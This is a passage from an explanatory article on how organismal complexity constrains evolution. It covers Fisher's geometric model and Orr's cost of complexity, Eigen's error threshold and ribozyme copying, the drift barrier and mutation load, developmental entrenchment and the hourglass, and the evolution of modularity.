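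Orr's result also depends on the assumptions that every mutation affects every trait (universal pleiotropy), that the total size of a mutation does not depend on the number of traits, that all directions in trait space are equivalent, and that the optimum does not move. Later work has relaxed each of these assumptions.

### Mutations that affect only some traits

Welch and Waxman (2003), in *Modularity and the Cost of Complexity*, tested whether the cost depends on universal pleiotropy, the assumption that every mutation affects every trait. A mutation that affects fewer traits has less to disrupt, so relaxing this assumption should reduce the cost. When they let each mutation affect only a subset of traits, the cost fell only to a limited extent, and they concluded that Orr's finding is robust.

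Orr's formula shows why modularity helps so little. Suppose 100 traits form ten modules of ten traits each. If every module is equally far from its own optimum, modularity makes no difference. Each mutation disturbs only ten traits, but the module it affects accounts for only part of the organism's total distance from the optimum, so a mutation of the same size is more likely to overshoot. The two effects cancel, and mutations of size 0.2 still help 16 per cent of the time.

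Modularity does help if one module is badly adapted and the other nine are already at their best. In the bad module, 38 per cent of mutations of size 0.2 are improvements, but nine mutations in ten fall in the other modules and do harm, so fewer than 4 per cent of all mutations help. These bring larger gains, and the population adapts almost four times as fast as it would with universal pleiotropy. Adding more modules of the same size still cannot remove the 1/n factor, because a smaller share of mutations then falls in the badly adapted module.

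Modularity can even slow adaptation. If a mutation has a fixed, very small effect on each trait it changes, a mutation confined to one of ten modules changes a tenth as many traits. When all the modules need improvement, the population then adapts about a tenth as fast.

Modularity also changes which traits improve first. *Module-Selection Balance in the Evolution of Modular Organisms* (Kim, Ardell and Kryazhimskiy, 2026) compared universal pleiotropy with full modularity in organisms with two traits, one under stronger selection than the other. With universal pleiotropy, the strongly selected trait approached its best value exponentially faster than the other, but with full modularity the two traits eventually improved at the same rate, because a module that gets ahead has fewer and smaller improvements left.

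One cost of complexity does not depend on pleiotropy. In a finite population, drift sometimes spreads slightly harmful mutations, so the population never quite stays at the optimum. Tenaillon gives the resulting loss of fitness as about n/4N, where n is the number of traits and N is the effective size of the population (roughly, the number of individuals that contribute to the next generation). An organism with 100 traits would lose 2.5 per cent of its fitness in a population of 1,000 but only 0.0025 per cent in a population of a million. The size of mutations and the presence of modules do not change this figure. The loss is tiny in most large populations, but it means that complexity can lower the fitness at which adaptation stops as well as slow adaptation down.

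### How big a mutation is in a complex organism

Orr gave mutations the same total size r in simple and complex organisms, so a mutation in a complex organism affects each trait less. If the typical effect on each trait is fixed instead, total size grows with √n, where n is the number of traits. Hwang, Park and Krug (2017), in *Genotypic Complexity of Fisher's Geometric Model*, note that Orr's choice is closer to Fisher's original but appears to have less support from measurements.

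The choice greatly affects how much complexity is predicted to slow adaptation. Suppose each mutation changes a typical trait by 0.02 when the population is at distance 1 from the optimum, so that total size is again 0.2 in an organism with 100 traits. Between 25 and 100 traits, the speed of adaptation falls by a factor of about 4, compared with 11 under Orr's assumption. Between 100 and 400 traits, it falls by a factor of more than 20,000, compared with about 50, because mutations at 400 traits are so large that only about 3 in 100,000 help. Fixing the effect per trait therefore makes added complexity slow adaptation less at first and then far more, unless the population is far from the optimum or the effects are very small.

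Hwang and colleagues also replaced the model's endless supply of new mutations with a fixed set, each present or absent, and built the fitness landscape of all their combinations. Although fitness has a single peak in trait space, these landscapes can have many local peaks, even with one trait, because two mutations that each help alone may overshoot the optimum when combined. Adding traits makes the landscape more rugged in some conditions and smoother in others, so an organism that is complex in Orr's sense need not face the kind of landscape that traps populations in Kauffman's model.

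### Fewer dimensions than traits

Real traits differ in how strongly they affect fitness, and mutations tend to change some combinations of traits more than others. Martin and Lenormand (2006), in *A General Multivariate Extension of Fisher's Geometrical Model*, allowed for both. They showed that mutations then have fitness effects similar to those in an organism with far fewer independent traits, and this smaller number of traits is called the effective dimension.

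Each independent direction in trait space has a weight, which is larger if mutations vary more in that direction or selection acts on it more strongly. The effective dimension is the square of the sum of the weights, divided by the sum of their squares. For 100 directions with equal weights, it is 100. If ten of the directions have a weight of 10 and the other ninety have a weight of 0.1, it is about 12.

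The measured effects of mutations suggest that the effective dimension is low. In an organism at its optimum, the harm a mutation does is the sum of contributions from every direction in which it moves the organism. If hundreds of directions were equally important, differences among these contributions would average out, and nearly all mutations would be about equally harmful. In real organisms, the harm varies widely. Tenaillon infers that either the number of dimensions is small or universal pleiotropy is wrong.

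Martin and Lenormand compared the measured fitness effects of mutations across species, using the number of genes as a stand-in for complexity. As they expected, mutations in more complex organisms were more harmful on average and their effects varied less, but the shape of the distribution of effects differed little between *E. coli* and nematodes or fruit flies. They concluded that there may be a cost of complexity, though a much weaker one than earlier theory suggested.

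Tenaillon reports that this approach gives an effective dimension of about 0.5 for bacteria, 1 for yeast and 3 for a nematode worm. If those figures are right, Orr's penalty is only slightly larger for a worm than for a yeast cell. But 0.5 can't be a literal count of traits, and other methods give quite different answers. Studies of helpful mutations gave 3 for the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* and 26 for *E. coli*, and estimates from the fitness levels at which two viruses settled were 10 and 40. A virus is unlikely to be more complex than a worm. Tenaillon suggests that the low estimates may reflect how many traits a single mutation affects, and recommends modelling long-term adaptation with more dimensions and restricted pleiotropy.

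More recent work also points to a small number of dimensions. *Complex versus Complicated Systems Biology, Universality versus Detailed Modelling* (2026) reviews simulations and experiments, including some on bacteria under stress or exposed to antibiotics, in which the states of cells varied mainly along a few directions. The review attributes this to evolved robustness, which returns a cell toward its usual state from most directions and leaves only a few open to change. Having few open directions reduces the number of ways a mutation can do harm, but the population will have trouble reaching an optimum that lies in a closed direction.

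### When the optimum moves

Orr's model describes a population adapting to a sudden change in its environment, after which the optimum stays fixed. In a gradually changing climate, the optimum keeps moving. Matuszewski, Hermisson and Kopp (2014) analysed this case in *Fisher's Geometric Model with a Moving Optimum* and found that more complex organisms adapt by larger steps, whereas under a fixed optimum they adapt by smaller ones.

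The larger steps result from slower adaptation. A complex organism waits longer for a helpful mutation because a mutation can go wrong in more ways. Meanwhile the optimum moves farther away, and mutations that would once have overshot it become improvements, even if they have considerable side effects on other traits. Later steps often repair those side effects instead of following the optimum in the direction it is moving. Matuszewski and colleagues held the effect of mutations on each trait constant, so mutations were also larger overall in their complex organisms, but they attribute the larger steps mainly to the longer wait.

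They see no contradiction with Orr, and their simulations suggest that the cost of complexity can be more serious when the optimum moves. A population that adapts slowly will reach a fixed optimum late, but it may fall so far behind a moving one that it dies out. In the simulations, complex organisms went extinct sooner on average and could tolerate only slower environmental change.

*The geometry of evolutionary conflict* models a different problem, in which two parties with conflicting interests pull a trait toward different optima. In this model, the conflict also keeps the organism's other traits away from their optima, even though both parties favor the same values for them. Each trait's distance from its optimum is about the same regardless of the number of traits, n, so the organism's total distance from the optimum grows roughly with √n.

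## Copying errors as a limit on genome size

Orr's cost of complexity concerns how quickly a population finds improvements. The population must also keep them, even though copying a genome introduces new errors. Kauffman and Levin's second limit is that these mutations can move a population of complex organisms off a fitness peak it has already reached.

Kauffman and Levin consider an organism with N genes, each with a better and a worse variant. They assume that each gene's share of total fitness shrinks as 1/N, while its mutation rate stays the same. Suppose that replacing all the worse variants with the better ones raises fitness by 1, and that each variant mutates into the other once in 100,000 copies. With 100 genes, selection keeps the worse variants down to about 0.1 per cent. With 10,000 genes they make up about 9 per cent, and with 100,000 genes about 38 per cent, not far from the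 50 per cent expected without selection.

This result, like the complexity catastrophe, depends on each gene's effect shrinking as the genome grows. In *Selforganization of Matter and the Evolution of Biological Macromolecules*, Eigen (1971) derived a limit on genome size that applies even if every site matters as much in a long sequence as in a short one.

### The error threshold

Suppose a sequence has L sites, and copying gets each site wrong with probability u. A copy is then perfect with probability (1 − u)^L. In the simplest case, one sequence, the master, makes σ copies in the time that any mutant makes one. Mutants almost never turn back into the master, because that would take an exact reversal of their errors. For every copy a mutant makes, the master makes σ(1 − u)^L perfect copies of itself, and it persists only if this number is greater than 1. For small u, that condition is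 approximately

L < ln σ / u

The table gives the longest sequence that selection can maintain when ln σ = 1, which means the master sequence copies itself about 2.7 times as fast as the mutants.

| Error rate per site (u) | Longest sequence | Where such a rate occurs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 sites | An optimistic figure for RNA copying without proteins |
| 0.0001 | 10,000 sites | Many RNA viruses, roughly |
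| 10^−8 | 100 million sites | Humans, roughly, per generation |

A larger advantage raises the limit only a little, because the limit is proportional to the logarithm of σ. Raising σ from 2.7 to 1,000 makes the limit about seven times higher, whereas making copying 100 times more accurate makes it 100 times higher. Eigen concluded that copying has to become more accurate as the amount of genetic information grows. As u approaches zero, the limit grows without bound, and u is nearly zero when computers copy files.

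As the genome gets longer, the master sequence becomes rare well before it disappears. With u = 0.01 and σ = 2.7, a master sequence of 50 sites makes up 38 per cent of the population, one of 90 sites makes up 6 per cent, and one of 100 sites cannot persist.

*Quasispecies Made Simple* (Bull, Meyers and Lachmann, 2005) distinguishes the error threshold, the mutation rate above which a population loses its fittest type, from extinction. In one example, a fitter type leaves three offspring and a less fit type leaves two, but the fitter type suffers harmful mutations at twice the rate. When mutation spoils half of the fitter type's offspring and a quarter of the other's, each leaves 1.5 intact offspring. At higher mutation rates the less fit type takes over, and the population survives until mutation spoils half of that type's offspring too. Bull and colleagues therefore argue that drugs that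 cure viral infections by raising the mutation rate work by causing extinction, which the error threshold does not describe.

### Eigen's paradox

The first genes presumably had no protein enzymes to copy them. *Local Neutral Networks Help Maintain Inaccurately Replicating Ribozymes* (Szilágyi, Kun and Szathmáry, 2014) calls an error rate of 1 per cent optimistic for that period. That rate limits a genome to about 100 letters, enough to encode a protein of only 33 amino acids. Eigen's paradox is that accurate copying needs enzymes, but a genome that encodes them has to be longer than inaccurate copying allows.

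Part of the answer may be that early enzymes were made of RNA rather than protein. RNA can both store genetic information and speed up chemical reactions, and many RNA enzymes, or ribozymes, have fewer than 100 letters. A ribozyme that copied RNA slightly more accurately would allow longer sequences to persist, and some of those might copy more accurately still.

Selection also preserves what a ribozyme does, whatever its exact sequence. Kun, Santos and Szathmáry (2005), in *Real ribozymes suggest a relaxed error threshold*, used data on 325 mutants of two natural ribozymes to predict how well other variants would work. Between 22 and 26 per cent of single mutations were neutral. If λ is the neutral share, the limit is approximately

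L < ln σ / (u(1 − λ))

Kun and colleagues calculated that with one error per 1,000 letters, the limit is 7,000 to 8,000 letters, enough for more than 100 genes of 70 letters each. Neutral mutations account for little of this increase. A λ of about a quarter raises the limit by only a third, and *Phenotypic error threshold; additivity and epistasis in RNA evolution* also finds only a limited gain for plausible values of λ. Most of the increase comes from σ, which Kun and colleagues estimated at 318 for one ribozyme and 386 for the other, so ln σ is nearly 6 instead of 1.

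Szilágyi and colleagues calculated that copying with 99 per cent accuracy could maintain any one of 305 known ribozymes and aptamers (RNAs that bind particular molecules). But an organism needs many such genes at once. They also cite an estimate that recombination within early genomes raised the limit by about 30 per cent.

Experimenters have observed the threshold in the laboratory. Papastavrou, Horning and Joyce (2024), in *RNA-catalyzed evolution of catalytic RNA*, used two ribozymes to copy the hammerhead, an RNA of about 34 letters that cuts other RNA. Each full cycle copied the hammerhead into its complementary strand and back. Over that cycle, the older ribozyme was 81.4 per cent accurate per letter and the newer one was 89.1 per cent accurate. Only hammerheads that could still cut RNA went on to the next cycle.

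The hammerhead has 12 essential letters. At these average accuracies, all 12 would remain unchanged through a cycle about 8 per cent of the time with the older ribozyme and 25 per cent with the newer one. Over eight rounds, the population copied by the older ribozyme drifted toward random sequences and lost nearly all its ability to cut. The other population kept its function and produced variants fitter than the original, mainly because they were easier to copy. The RNA still depended on protein enzymes to amplify the survivors between rounds.

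Even the newer ribozyme is not accurate enough to maintain itself. If Kun and colleagues' values of σ and λ applied to it, its accuracy of 89.1 per cent could maintain a sequence of up to about 70 letters, but ribozymes of its class have at least 150.

*A small polymerase ribozyme that can synthesize itself and its complementary strand* (Gianni, Kwok and colleagues, 2026) reports a much smaller copying ribozyme, QT45, which has 45 letters. It makes its complementary strand with 94.1 per cent accuracy per letter. If it were equally accurate when copying that strand to remake itself, the same formula would allow roughly 50 to 65 letters, depending on how many mutations are neutral, so QT45 might be just short enough.

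Speed is a bigger problem for QT45. Each of the two copying steps yields only about 0.2 per cent of the possible product in 72 days, and a third of the ribozyme, which has a half-life of about 117 days, decays in that time. Gianni and colleagues have not yet joined the two steps into a complete cycle, and they had to supply a chosen set of building blocks to make QT45 from its complement.

### Proofreading and the drift barrier

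Protein enzymes raised the limit further by correcting their own copying errors. If a proofreading enzyme corrects nine errors in ten, u falls tenfold and the longest sustainable genome becomes ten times longer. Most RNA viruses lack such an enzyme, and many have genomes of around 10,000 letters. Coronaviruses have an enzyme that removes wrongly paired letters, and their genomes of about 30,000 letters are among the longest RNA genomes known. When virologists disabled the enzyme in the original SARS virus, the mutation rate rose about twentyfold. Cells with DNA genomes combine proofreading with later repair, and *E. coli* ends up with less than one error per billion letters copied.

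In 1991 the geneticist John Drake noticed that microbes with DNA genomes have nearly the same mutation rate per genome, about 0.003 per replication, although their genomes range from several thousand letters to tens of millions. Under this pattern, known as Drake's rule, a microbe with a genome ten times longer makes about a tenth as many errors per letter. *Hypercycle* gives a looser version, in which genome length is roughly the inverse of the error rate per letter, so each copy of the genome has about one error. That fits RNA viruses better than DNA microbes, which make some 300 times fewer errors per genome.

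DNA microbes copy their genomes far more accurately than the error threshold requires, so the threshold does not explain Drake's rule. At 0.003 errors per genome copied, 99.7 per cent of copies are perfect, and a master sequence with an advantage of only 0.3 per cent could persist.

In 2010 the geneticist Michael Lynch proposed an explanation called the drift barrier. Selection usually favours more accurate copying because accurate lineages pass on fewer harmful mutations, although mutator strains, which have high error rates, sometimes outcompete them. As copying improves, fewer errors remain, so each further improvement brings a smaller advantage. Once that advantage falls below about one divided by the effective population size, genetic drift outweighs selection and the error rate stops falling. Selection can act on an advantage of one in 100 million in a population of 100 million, but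 in a population of 10,000 it cannot act reliably on advantages smaller than one in 10,000.

The hypothesis predicts less accurate copying in species with small populations, which large organisms tend to have. The human rate of about 10^−8 errors per letter per generation is more than 20 times that of *E. coli*, but part of the gap is due to the many rounds of cell division in a human generation.

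Drift alone is unlikely to explain why mutation rates in bacteria do not fall further. If an asexual strain halved its harmful mutation rate from 0.002 to 0.001 per genome, its fitness would eventually rise by about 0.1 per cent, easily enough for selection to favour the change in a population of millions. Unless the available improvements are far smaller than that, something else must also stop the rate from falling. One candidate is the time and energy that accurate copying takes.

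Small populations also have trouble keeping a fit sequence at a given error rate. *Critical Mutation Rate Has an Exponential Dependence on Population Size* simulated populations of different sizes on a landscape with two peaks, and compared the results with a formula in which the error threshold is lower in a finite population than in an infinite one. Large organisms tend to have long genomes, relatively high mutation rates, and populations in which selection is weak.

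### Why the human genome can exceed the simple limit

The human genome has about three billion letters, 30 times the limit in the table. At an error rate of 10^−8, an average egg or sperm has about 30 new mutations, 10,000 times the figure in Drake's rule. Only about one in ten trillion eggs or sperm would be a perfect copy.

Most of these mutations do no harm. Comparisons with other mammals suggest that selection preserves about a tenth of the human genome, or 300 million letters. If λ is 0.9, the simple limit rises from 100 million letters to a billion, which is still a third of the genome. About three of the 30 mutations in an egg or sperm fall at preserved sites, so a child inherits about six from both parents combined. Some of those are also harmless, so six is a high estimate of the number of new harmful mutations.

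The remaining gap depends on how mutations combine. Eigen's simple case assumes that only the first error lowers fitness. If every harmful mutation instead lowers fitness by the same proportion s, the threshold disappears. In a very large population, the average number of harmful mutations per genome then settles at U/s, where U is the number of new ones per generation, and the share of genomes with none is e^(−U/s). With U = 1 and s = 0.1, that share is 45 in a million. It shrinks smoothly as U grows and never reaches zero. A sharp threshold requires later errors to do less damage than earlier ones, and even then some fitness landscapes do not have one.

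If each harmful mutation reduced a person's fitness by 1 per cent and each child had six new ones, the average person would carry about 600. Someone with none would be about 400 times as fit as the average, but nobody is free of harmful mutations, and selection acts only on differences between people who exist. Most people would carry within about 25 of the average number, and someone with 25 more than average would be about a fifth less fit. The species could therefore survive without some people having hundreds of times as many children as others. To offset the new mutations, parents would need to carry on average only about six fewer than their generation as a whole, counting each parent once per child.

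This balance would be hard to maintain without sex. An asexual parent with ten harmful mutations has offspring with at least ten, unless a rare mutation reverses one. In a finite population, the lineages with the fewest harmful mutations eventually die out by chance, and then the next best do too. Geneticists call this Muller's ratchet. Sex can rebuild the lost genotypes. If two parents each carry single copies of ten harmful mutations, all at different places in the genome, their children inherit ten on average, but about 6 per cent inherit six or fewer. Other children inherit more than ten, and when they fail to reproduce, selection removes many harmful mutations at once. Sex helps even more if each additional mutation does more damage than the last.

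Sex does not help much against mutations that are too slightly harmful for selection to act on. The long-term effective size of the human population was probably near 10,000, so mutations that lower fitness by much less than one part in 10,000 spread almost as often as neutral ones. If adding genes reduces the effect of each, as Kauffman and Levin assume, more mutations fall into this class as an organism becomes more complex.

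## Why early steps of development resist change

Mutations that disrupt an early step in building the embryo often do serious damage. A mutation that alters where the head forms, for example, affects everything that later develops there. Because selection quickly removes such harmful mutations, it preserves genes that act early but can rarely improve them. The Austrian zoologist Rupert Riedl and the American philosopher William Wimsatt both argued that these genes become harder to improve over time, because new features come to depend on old ones.

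### Burden and generative entrenchment

Riedl defined the burden of a feature as the number of other features that depend on it. He counted 881 nested parts in a typical backbone, from the column as a whole down to features such as a projection on a single vertebra. Losing the column would disrupt all of them, whereas changing one projection may affect almost nothing else. In a book published in English in 1978, Riedl estimated that a feature with a thousand times the burden stays fixed a hundred times as long (quoted in Schmitt 2026, *Form and Law*).

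Wimsatt's term "generative entrenchment" applies to anything that helps build an organism, including genes, behaviours and regular features of the environment. In *Generative Entrenchment, Modularity and Evolvability*, Wimsatt and Schank (2004) picture development as a network, with arrows from each part or event to those it affects. A feature is more entrenched if more of the network lies downstream of it.

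Few other features depend on a new feature at first, but later ones may build on it. *Historical contingency and entrenchment in protein evolution under purifying selection* (2014) reports a similar process in simulated proteins. Once a mutation had spread through a population, later mutations tended to make it more harmful to reverse. The tendency was modest, with reversal becoming more harmful over time for 60 per cent of the mutations.

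### The developmental lock

Wimsatt illustrated entrenchment in 1986 with an imaginary combination lock, which a chapter in *Conceptual Change in Biology* (Love, 2015) also describes. He adapted it from two locks invented by the economist Herbert Simon, each with ten wheels of ten positions. The first gives no clue until all ten wheels are right, so a thief needs about five billion tries on average. The second clicks whenever a wheel reaches its correct position, so the thief can solve the wheels one at a time, in about 50 tries altogether.

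In the developmental lock, the wheels on the left stand for early steps in development, and those on the right for later ones. Each wheel also clicks, but its correct position depends on the settings of all the wheels to its left. A thief who works from left to right still needs only about 50 tries, but moving any wheel changes the correct positions of all the wheels to its right.

Suppose the lock is open, and someone moves one wheel to another position that would work equally well for that wheel. Each wheel to its right then has a one in ten chance of still being correct. If the last wheel is moved, the lock always stays open. Moving the ninth leaves it open one time in ten, moving the eighth one time in 100, and moving the first only one time in a billion.

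Real features probably tolerate change better than the wheels do. If a feature changes and each of the d features that depend on it has a probability p of still working, independently of the others, the chance that the change is harmless is p^d.

| Number of dependents | Chance of no harm if p = 0.90 | Chance of no harm if p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 35% | 90% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 61% |
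| 100 | 0.003% | 37% |
| 500 | practically zero | 0.7% |

The chance falls exponentially because the model assumes that a change affects each dependent independently. In a real animal, the dependents often adjust together. If a mutation lengthens a leg bone, the muscles, nerves and blood vessels usually grow to fit without separate mutations. Riedl's estimate also suggests a smaller penalty than the lock does. Even with p at 0.99, going from one dependent to 1,000 makes a harmless change about 23,000 times rarer in the lock, whereas Riedl's features became only about 100 times more persistent.

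Entrenchment also helps a population keep what selection has built. In 1985 Kauffman simulated populations of 100 gene networks, each with 20 connections that contributed equally to fitness. After 1,000 generations, mutation had destroyed about half the connections, and Kauffman concluded that selection cannot maintain complex networks. When Schank and Wimsatt made connections with more dependents contribute more to fitness, the networks lost a similar share of their connections, but nearly all of those lost had few dependents.

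They later simulated networks of 248 connections, and selection maintained about 95 of them, compared with 10 or 11 in Kauffman's much smaller networks. The 95 were a smaller share of the total, but they included essentially all of the 56 most important connections. These important connections declined at first, then recovered because selection for them strengthened as the networks lost minor connections. A connection that adds 0.1 to fitness accounts for a tenth of the total when fitness is 1, but a fifth when fitness has fallen to 0.5.

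### The developmental hourglass

The earliest stages of development often vary more between species than the middle ones. A frog's egg divides completely, while a chick develops from a small disc on top of the yolk, yet the two embryos later look much more alike. If the earliest steps always had the most dependents, embryos of related species would instead be most alike at the start and diverge steadily afterwards. Galis (2023), in *Evolvability of Body Plans*, accepts that early changes can have cascading harmful effects but notes that this early variation casts doubt on the importance of these effects.

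Biologists call this pattern the developmental hourglass. Its waist is the phylotypic stage, when embryos of the same phylum (a major group such as the arthropods or the chordates) most resemble one another. For a long time the evidence came mostly from comparing how embryos looked, which leaves room for judgement about what counts as similar. Two studies in 2010 compared gene activity instead.

Alex Kalinka, Pavel Tomancak and colleagues measured gene activity every two hours in the embryos of six fruit fly species, whose lineages separated up to 40 million years ago. Gene activity differed least between the species in the middle of development, around the arthropod phylotypic stage. At each time point, models in which selection holds a gene's activity near an optimum best fitted the data for over 80 per cent of genes.

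Tomislav Domazet-Lošo and Diethard Tautz gave each zebrafish gene a rank by age, starting at 1 for the oldest genes. They estimated a gene's age from how widely related genes occur across the tree of life. For each stage of development, they then averaged the ranks of the active genes, giving more weight to more active genes. The average was lowest at the phylotypic stage, so the genes active then were the oldest overall. Data from flies and nematodes showed the same pattern.

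Gene age is indirect evidence, since an old gene can still change how it works. The fly study is more direct, but a stage can look conserved only because other stages adapted faster. Zalts and Yanai addressed this in 2017 by measuring gene activity in 20 strains of a nematode, with a design that removed the influence of selection for helpful mutations. Activity still varied least in the middle of embryonic development, which suggests that something restricts change at that stage.

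That restriction might come from intrinsic stability rather than entrenchment. In *Potential contribution of intrinsic developmental stability toward body plan conservation*, Uchida, Shigenobu and colleagues (2022) propose that the stages that evolve least are intrinsically stable. They compared nearly identical embryos of medaka, a small fish, and found that random variation in gene activity was smaller at stages that had changed less in evolution. If they are right, mutations rarely alter the middle stages, whereas entrenchment implies that mutations do alter them and usually harm the embryo. The nematode experiment cannot fully separate these explanations, because strains with lethal mutations would not have survived to be measured.

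The hourglass pattern is compatible with entrenchment if the middle stages have the most vulnerable steps depending on them. *An explanatory evo-devo model for the developmental hourglass* (2013) simulated networks of genes acting in successive stages. Failures concentrated in the middle stages and an hourglass appeared when genes acted more specifically at each later stage, but no hourglass appeared when specificity was the same throughout. Wimsatt and Schank suspect that early steps are entrenched within each lineage, but many different early routes lead to similar middle stages.

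Sea urchins show how much early development can change. Most species have a feeding larva that swims for weeks before becoming an adult. The Australian urchin *Heliocidaris erythrogramma* instead has a large, yolky egg and a simple, non-feeding larva that becomes a juvenile within days. Its adults resemble those of a close relative that still has the feeding larva. The yolk provides the food that the larva used to collect, and few adult features depend on the larva's feeding arms. In Wimsatt's terms, the lineage escaped entrenchment by preserving the function of the part it lost. Duplicated genes and modular organization can also allow early steps to change.

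Evolution can also replace the genes that build a structure while keeping the structure itself. *From genotypes to organisms* (2020) describes this as developmental system drift, in which different gene networks control similar body plans in closely related species. In the fruit fly *Drosophila*, the gene *bicoid* determines where the embryo forms its front end, and eggs from mothers without it develop no head or thorax. Flour beetles form heads without *bicoid*, so a gene can be indispensable in one species even though another builds the same structure without it.

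### Kernels and the Cambrian body plans

*Gene Regulatory Networks and the Evolution of Animal Body Plans* (Davidson and Erwin, 2006) argues that certain small gene circuits, called kernels, resist replacement. A kernel consists of genes that switch other genes on or off, and it marks out the region of the embryo where a particular body part will form. The circuit has only this task, although its individual genes may also work elsewhere. Each gene in the circuit needs signals from several others, so losing any one gene is likely to eliminate the body part.

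Their clearest example is a circuit that helps form the gut in both sea urchins and starfish, whose lineages separated about half a billion years ago. Five of its six genes encode proteins that switch other genes on or off, and one gene, *otx*, receives signals from three of those five. The connections within the circuit are the same in both animals, while many of the surrounding connections have changed. Genes at the edge of the network, such as those for digestive enzymes or skin pigment, change often because nothing else in the network depends on them.

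Kernels are more consistent with the hourglass pattern than the lock model is. They mark out body parts after the embryo has formed its basic layers, so earlier steps could vary as long as the kernels still receive suitable signals. Kernels are rigid partly because many other steps depend on them, as in the lock model, but also because their own genes depend on one another, which the lock model does not include.

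There is stronger evidence that some kernels have not changed than that kernels cannot change. Davidson and Erwin's second example is a heart circuit shared by flies and vertebrates, but some of its genes connect differently in the two groups, so at least some of its connections can change. Experiments that disable a kernel gene do not show what would happen if a mutation slightly altered one connection.

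Davidson and Erwin use kernels to explain why animals have evolved so few new body plans since the Cambrian, the period from about 539 to 487 million years ago. Fossils show that nearly all the phylum-level body plans existed by the early Cambrian. Animals have changed enormously since then, but later groups such as insects, land vertebrates and dinosaurs are variations on those plans. They argue that kernels formed by ordinary evolution before or near the start of the Cambrian, and that once an animal relied on them, its descendants could build on them but not take them apart.

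*A network analysis of early arthropod evolution* connects Riedl's burden to the biologist Jaroslav Flegr's theory of frozen evolution, which holds that a lineage becomes less able to produce major innovations as its parts become more interconnected. If that theory is right, complexity makes major improvements harder, though smaller ones may continue.

Part of the Cambrian pattern may be due to how biologists classify animals. They define phyla by differences between lineages that separated long ago, so a group that branched off recently is unlikely to count as a new phylum however unusual it becomes. The number of phyla is therefore a poor measure of how much innovation has slowed, but classification does not explain why the old body plans have lasted so long.

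### Frozen development or filled niches

Another possible explanation is ecological. The first animals with a new body plan were probably clumsy compared with their descendants. In the early Cambrian they had few competitors, but today they would have to compete with animals that have had hundreds of millions of years to adapt. New body plans might therefore still arise but fail to survive because other animals already fill the available niches, or ways of making a living.

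Mass extinctions provide a rough test, because they remove many competitors at once. The end-Permian extinction, about 252 million years ago, killed most marine species, but no new phylum is known to have appeared afterwards. This is some evidence for frozen development, but it is not decisive, because most phyla had survivors that could spread into the vacant niches, whereas the first Cambrian animals had no such rivals.

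A better test would be to rewire kernels in many small ways and raise the embryos with plenty of food and no competitors. If development is frozen, nearly all embryos with altered body plans should still die or become sterile adults. If filled niches are the main obstacle, many of these embryos should become fertile adults and fail only when they compete with ordinary animals.

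## How modularity arises and what it does for adaptation

Modularity is the usual reply to the claim that complex organisms are hard to improve. In a modular organism, fewer features depend on each part, which limits entrenchment. But it is not obvious why organisms would be modular, since modules mostly help with future improvements and natural selection favours whatever is fittest now.

### Two watchmakers

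Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, imagined two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, who build watches of 1,000 parts and keep having to answer the phone. When Tempus puts down an unfinished watch, it falls to pieces. Hora joins parts into stable assemblies of ten, joins ten of those into a larger assembly, and joins ten of the larger ones into a watch. When interrupted, Hora loses only the assembly he is working on.

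Suppose the phone has a 1 per cent chance of ringing each time either of them adds a part. To finish a watch, Tempus must add 1,000 parts in a row without a call, which happens about once in 23,000 attempts. Hora needs 111 uninterrupted runs of ten, and each attempt succeeds about 90 per cent of the time. If q is the chance of adding a part without interruption, the average number of parts a watchmaker adds before completing a run of n is

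(q^(−n) − 1) / (1 − q)

This is 10.6 for a run of ten and about 2.3 million for a run of 1,000. Hora therefore adds about 1,170 parts per watch, and Tempus adds about 2,000 times as many. Simon estimated the ratio at 4,000 because he counted five parts per attempt for Hora, although most attempts use all ten. A watch with twice as many parts would take Hora about twice as long and Tempus about 23,000 times as long.

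Simon did not take the figure seriously as biology, but he concluded that complex systems evolve much faster if they have stable intermediate forms. That is plausible for the first cells, which had to form from loose molecules. It matters less for later evolution, because every ancestor of a living animal was a working organism that did not fall apart between improvements. The harder problem for such an animal is changing one part without spoiling another.

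### Improving one function at a time

Wagner and Altenberg (1996) address that problem in *Complex Adaptations and the Evolution of Evolvability*. They start from programmers' attempts to improve software by random mutation and selection. In 1959 R. M. Friedberg mutated the code of programs, and nearly every change scrambled what the program did. John Koza later evolved useful programs through selection and recombination, swapping whole branches of their logical structure. Koza used recombination where Friedberg had used mutation, but the main difference was in how a change to the code altered the program's behaviour.

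The biological counterpart is the genotype-phenotype map, which describes how changes in genes alter traits. Wagner and Altenberg call the map modular if each gene mainly affects traits that serve the same function. Their main example is the fruit fly gene *eyeless*. When experimenters switched it on in other parts of the body, flies grew extra eyes on their wings, legs and antennae, with cornea, pigment and light-sensitive cells. The parts of the eye evidently develop as a unit that depends little on its surroundings.

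In Fisher's geometric model, modules help mainly when only some of them are badly adapted. Wagner and Altenberg think this is common, because a new environment usually makes new demands on only a few functions.

However, two animals can have identical bodies and equal fitness but differ only in what their mutations would do. Selection cannot distinguish them until those mutations occur. Wagner and Altenberg considered whether genes that make the map from genes to traits more modular could spread along with the helpful mutations they make possible. That can work in asexual organisms, but sexual reproduction soon separates these genes from the mutations. Wagner and Altenberg also suggested that when selection changes one trait and holds others steady, it favours genes that suppress mutations' side effects across those traits. In their simulation, the effects of mutations changed far more slowly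 than the trait itself and were still changing after thousands of generations.

Computer simulations make the origin of modularity harder to explain. In *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure*, Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues (2009) report that simulated evolution toward a fixed goal almost always produces non-modular designs, even when it starts from a modular one. Non-modular designs are far more numerous and usually slightly better, so there is nearly always some new link between modules that would raise fitness.

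### Changing goals with shared parts

Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon got around this in 2005 by changing the goal during evolution. They evolved electronic circuits built from a single type of logic gate. One goal was to report whether exactly one of inputs x and y was on AND exactly one of w and z was on. Every 20 generations, the goal switched between this and a version with OR in place of AND. Both goals contain the same two subproblems and differ only in how they combine the answers.

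Under the fixed "and" goal, evolution typically produced compact, tangled circuits, such as one with 10 gates. Under switching goals, it produced modular circuits, such as one with 11 gates in three modules, two that each solved a subproblem and one that combined their outputs. When the goal changed, rewiring a few connections was enough to meet the new one. Switching between unrelated goals produced no modules and usually left the population unable to meet either goal. Kashtan and Alon also saw modules form in simulated neural networks.

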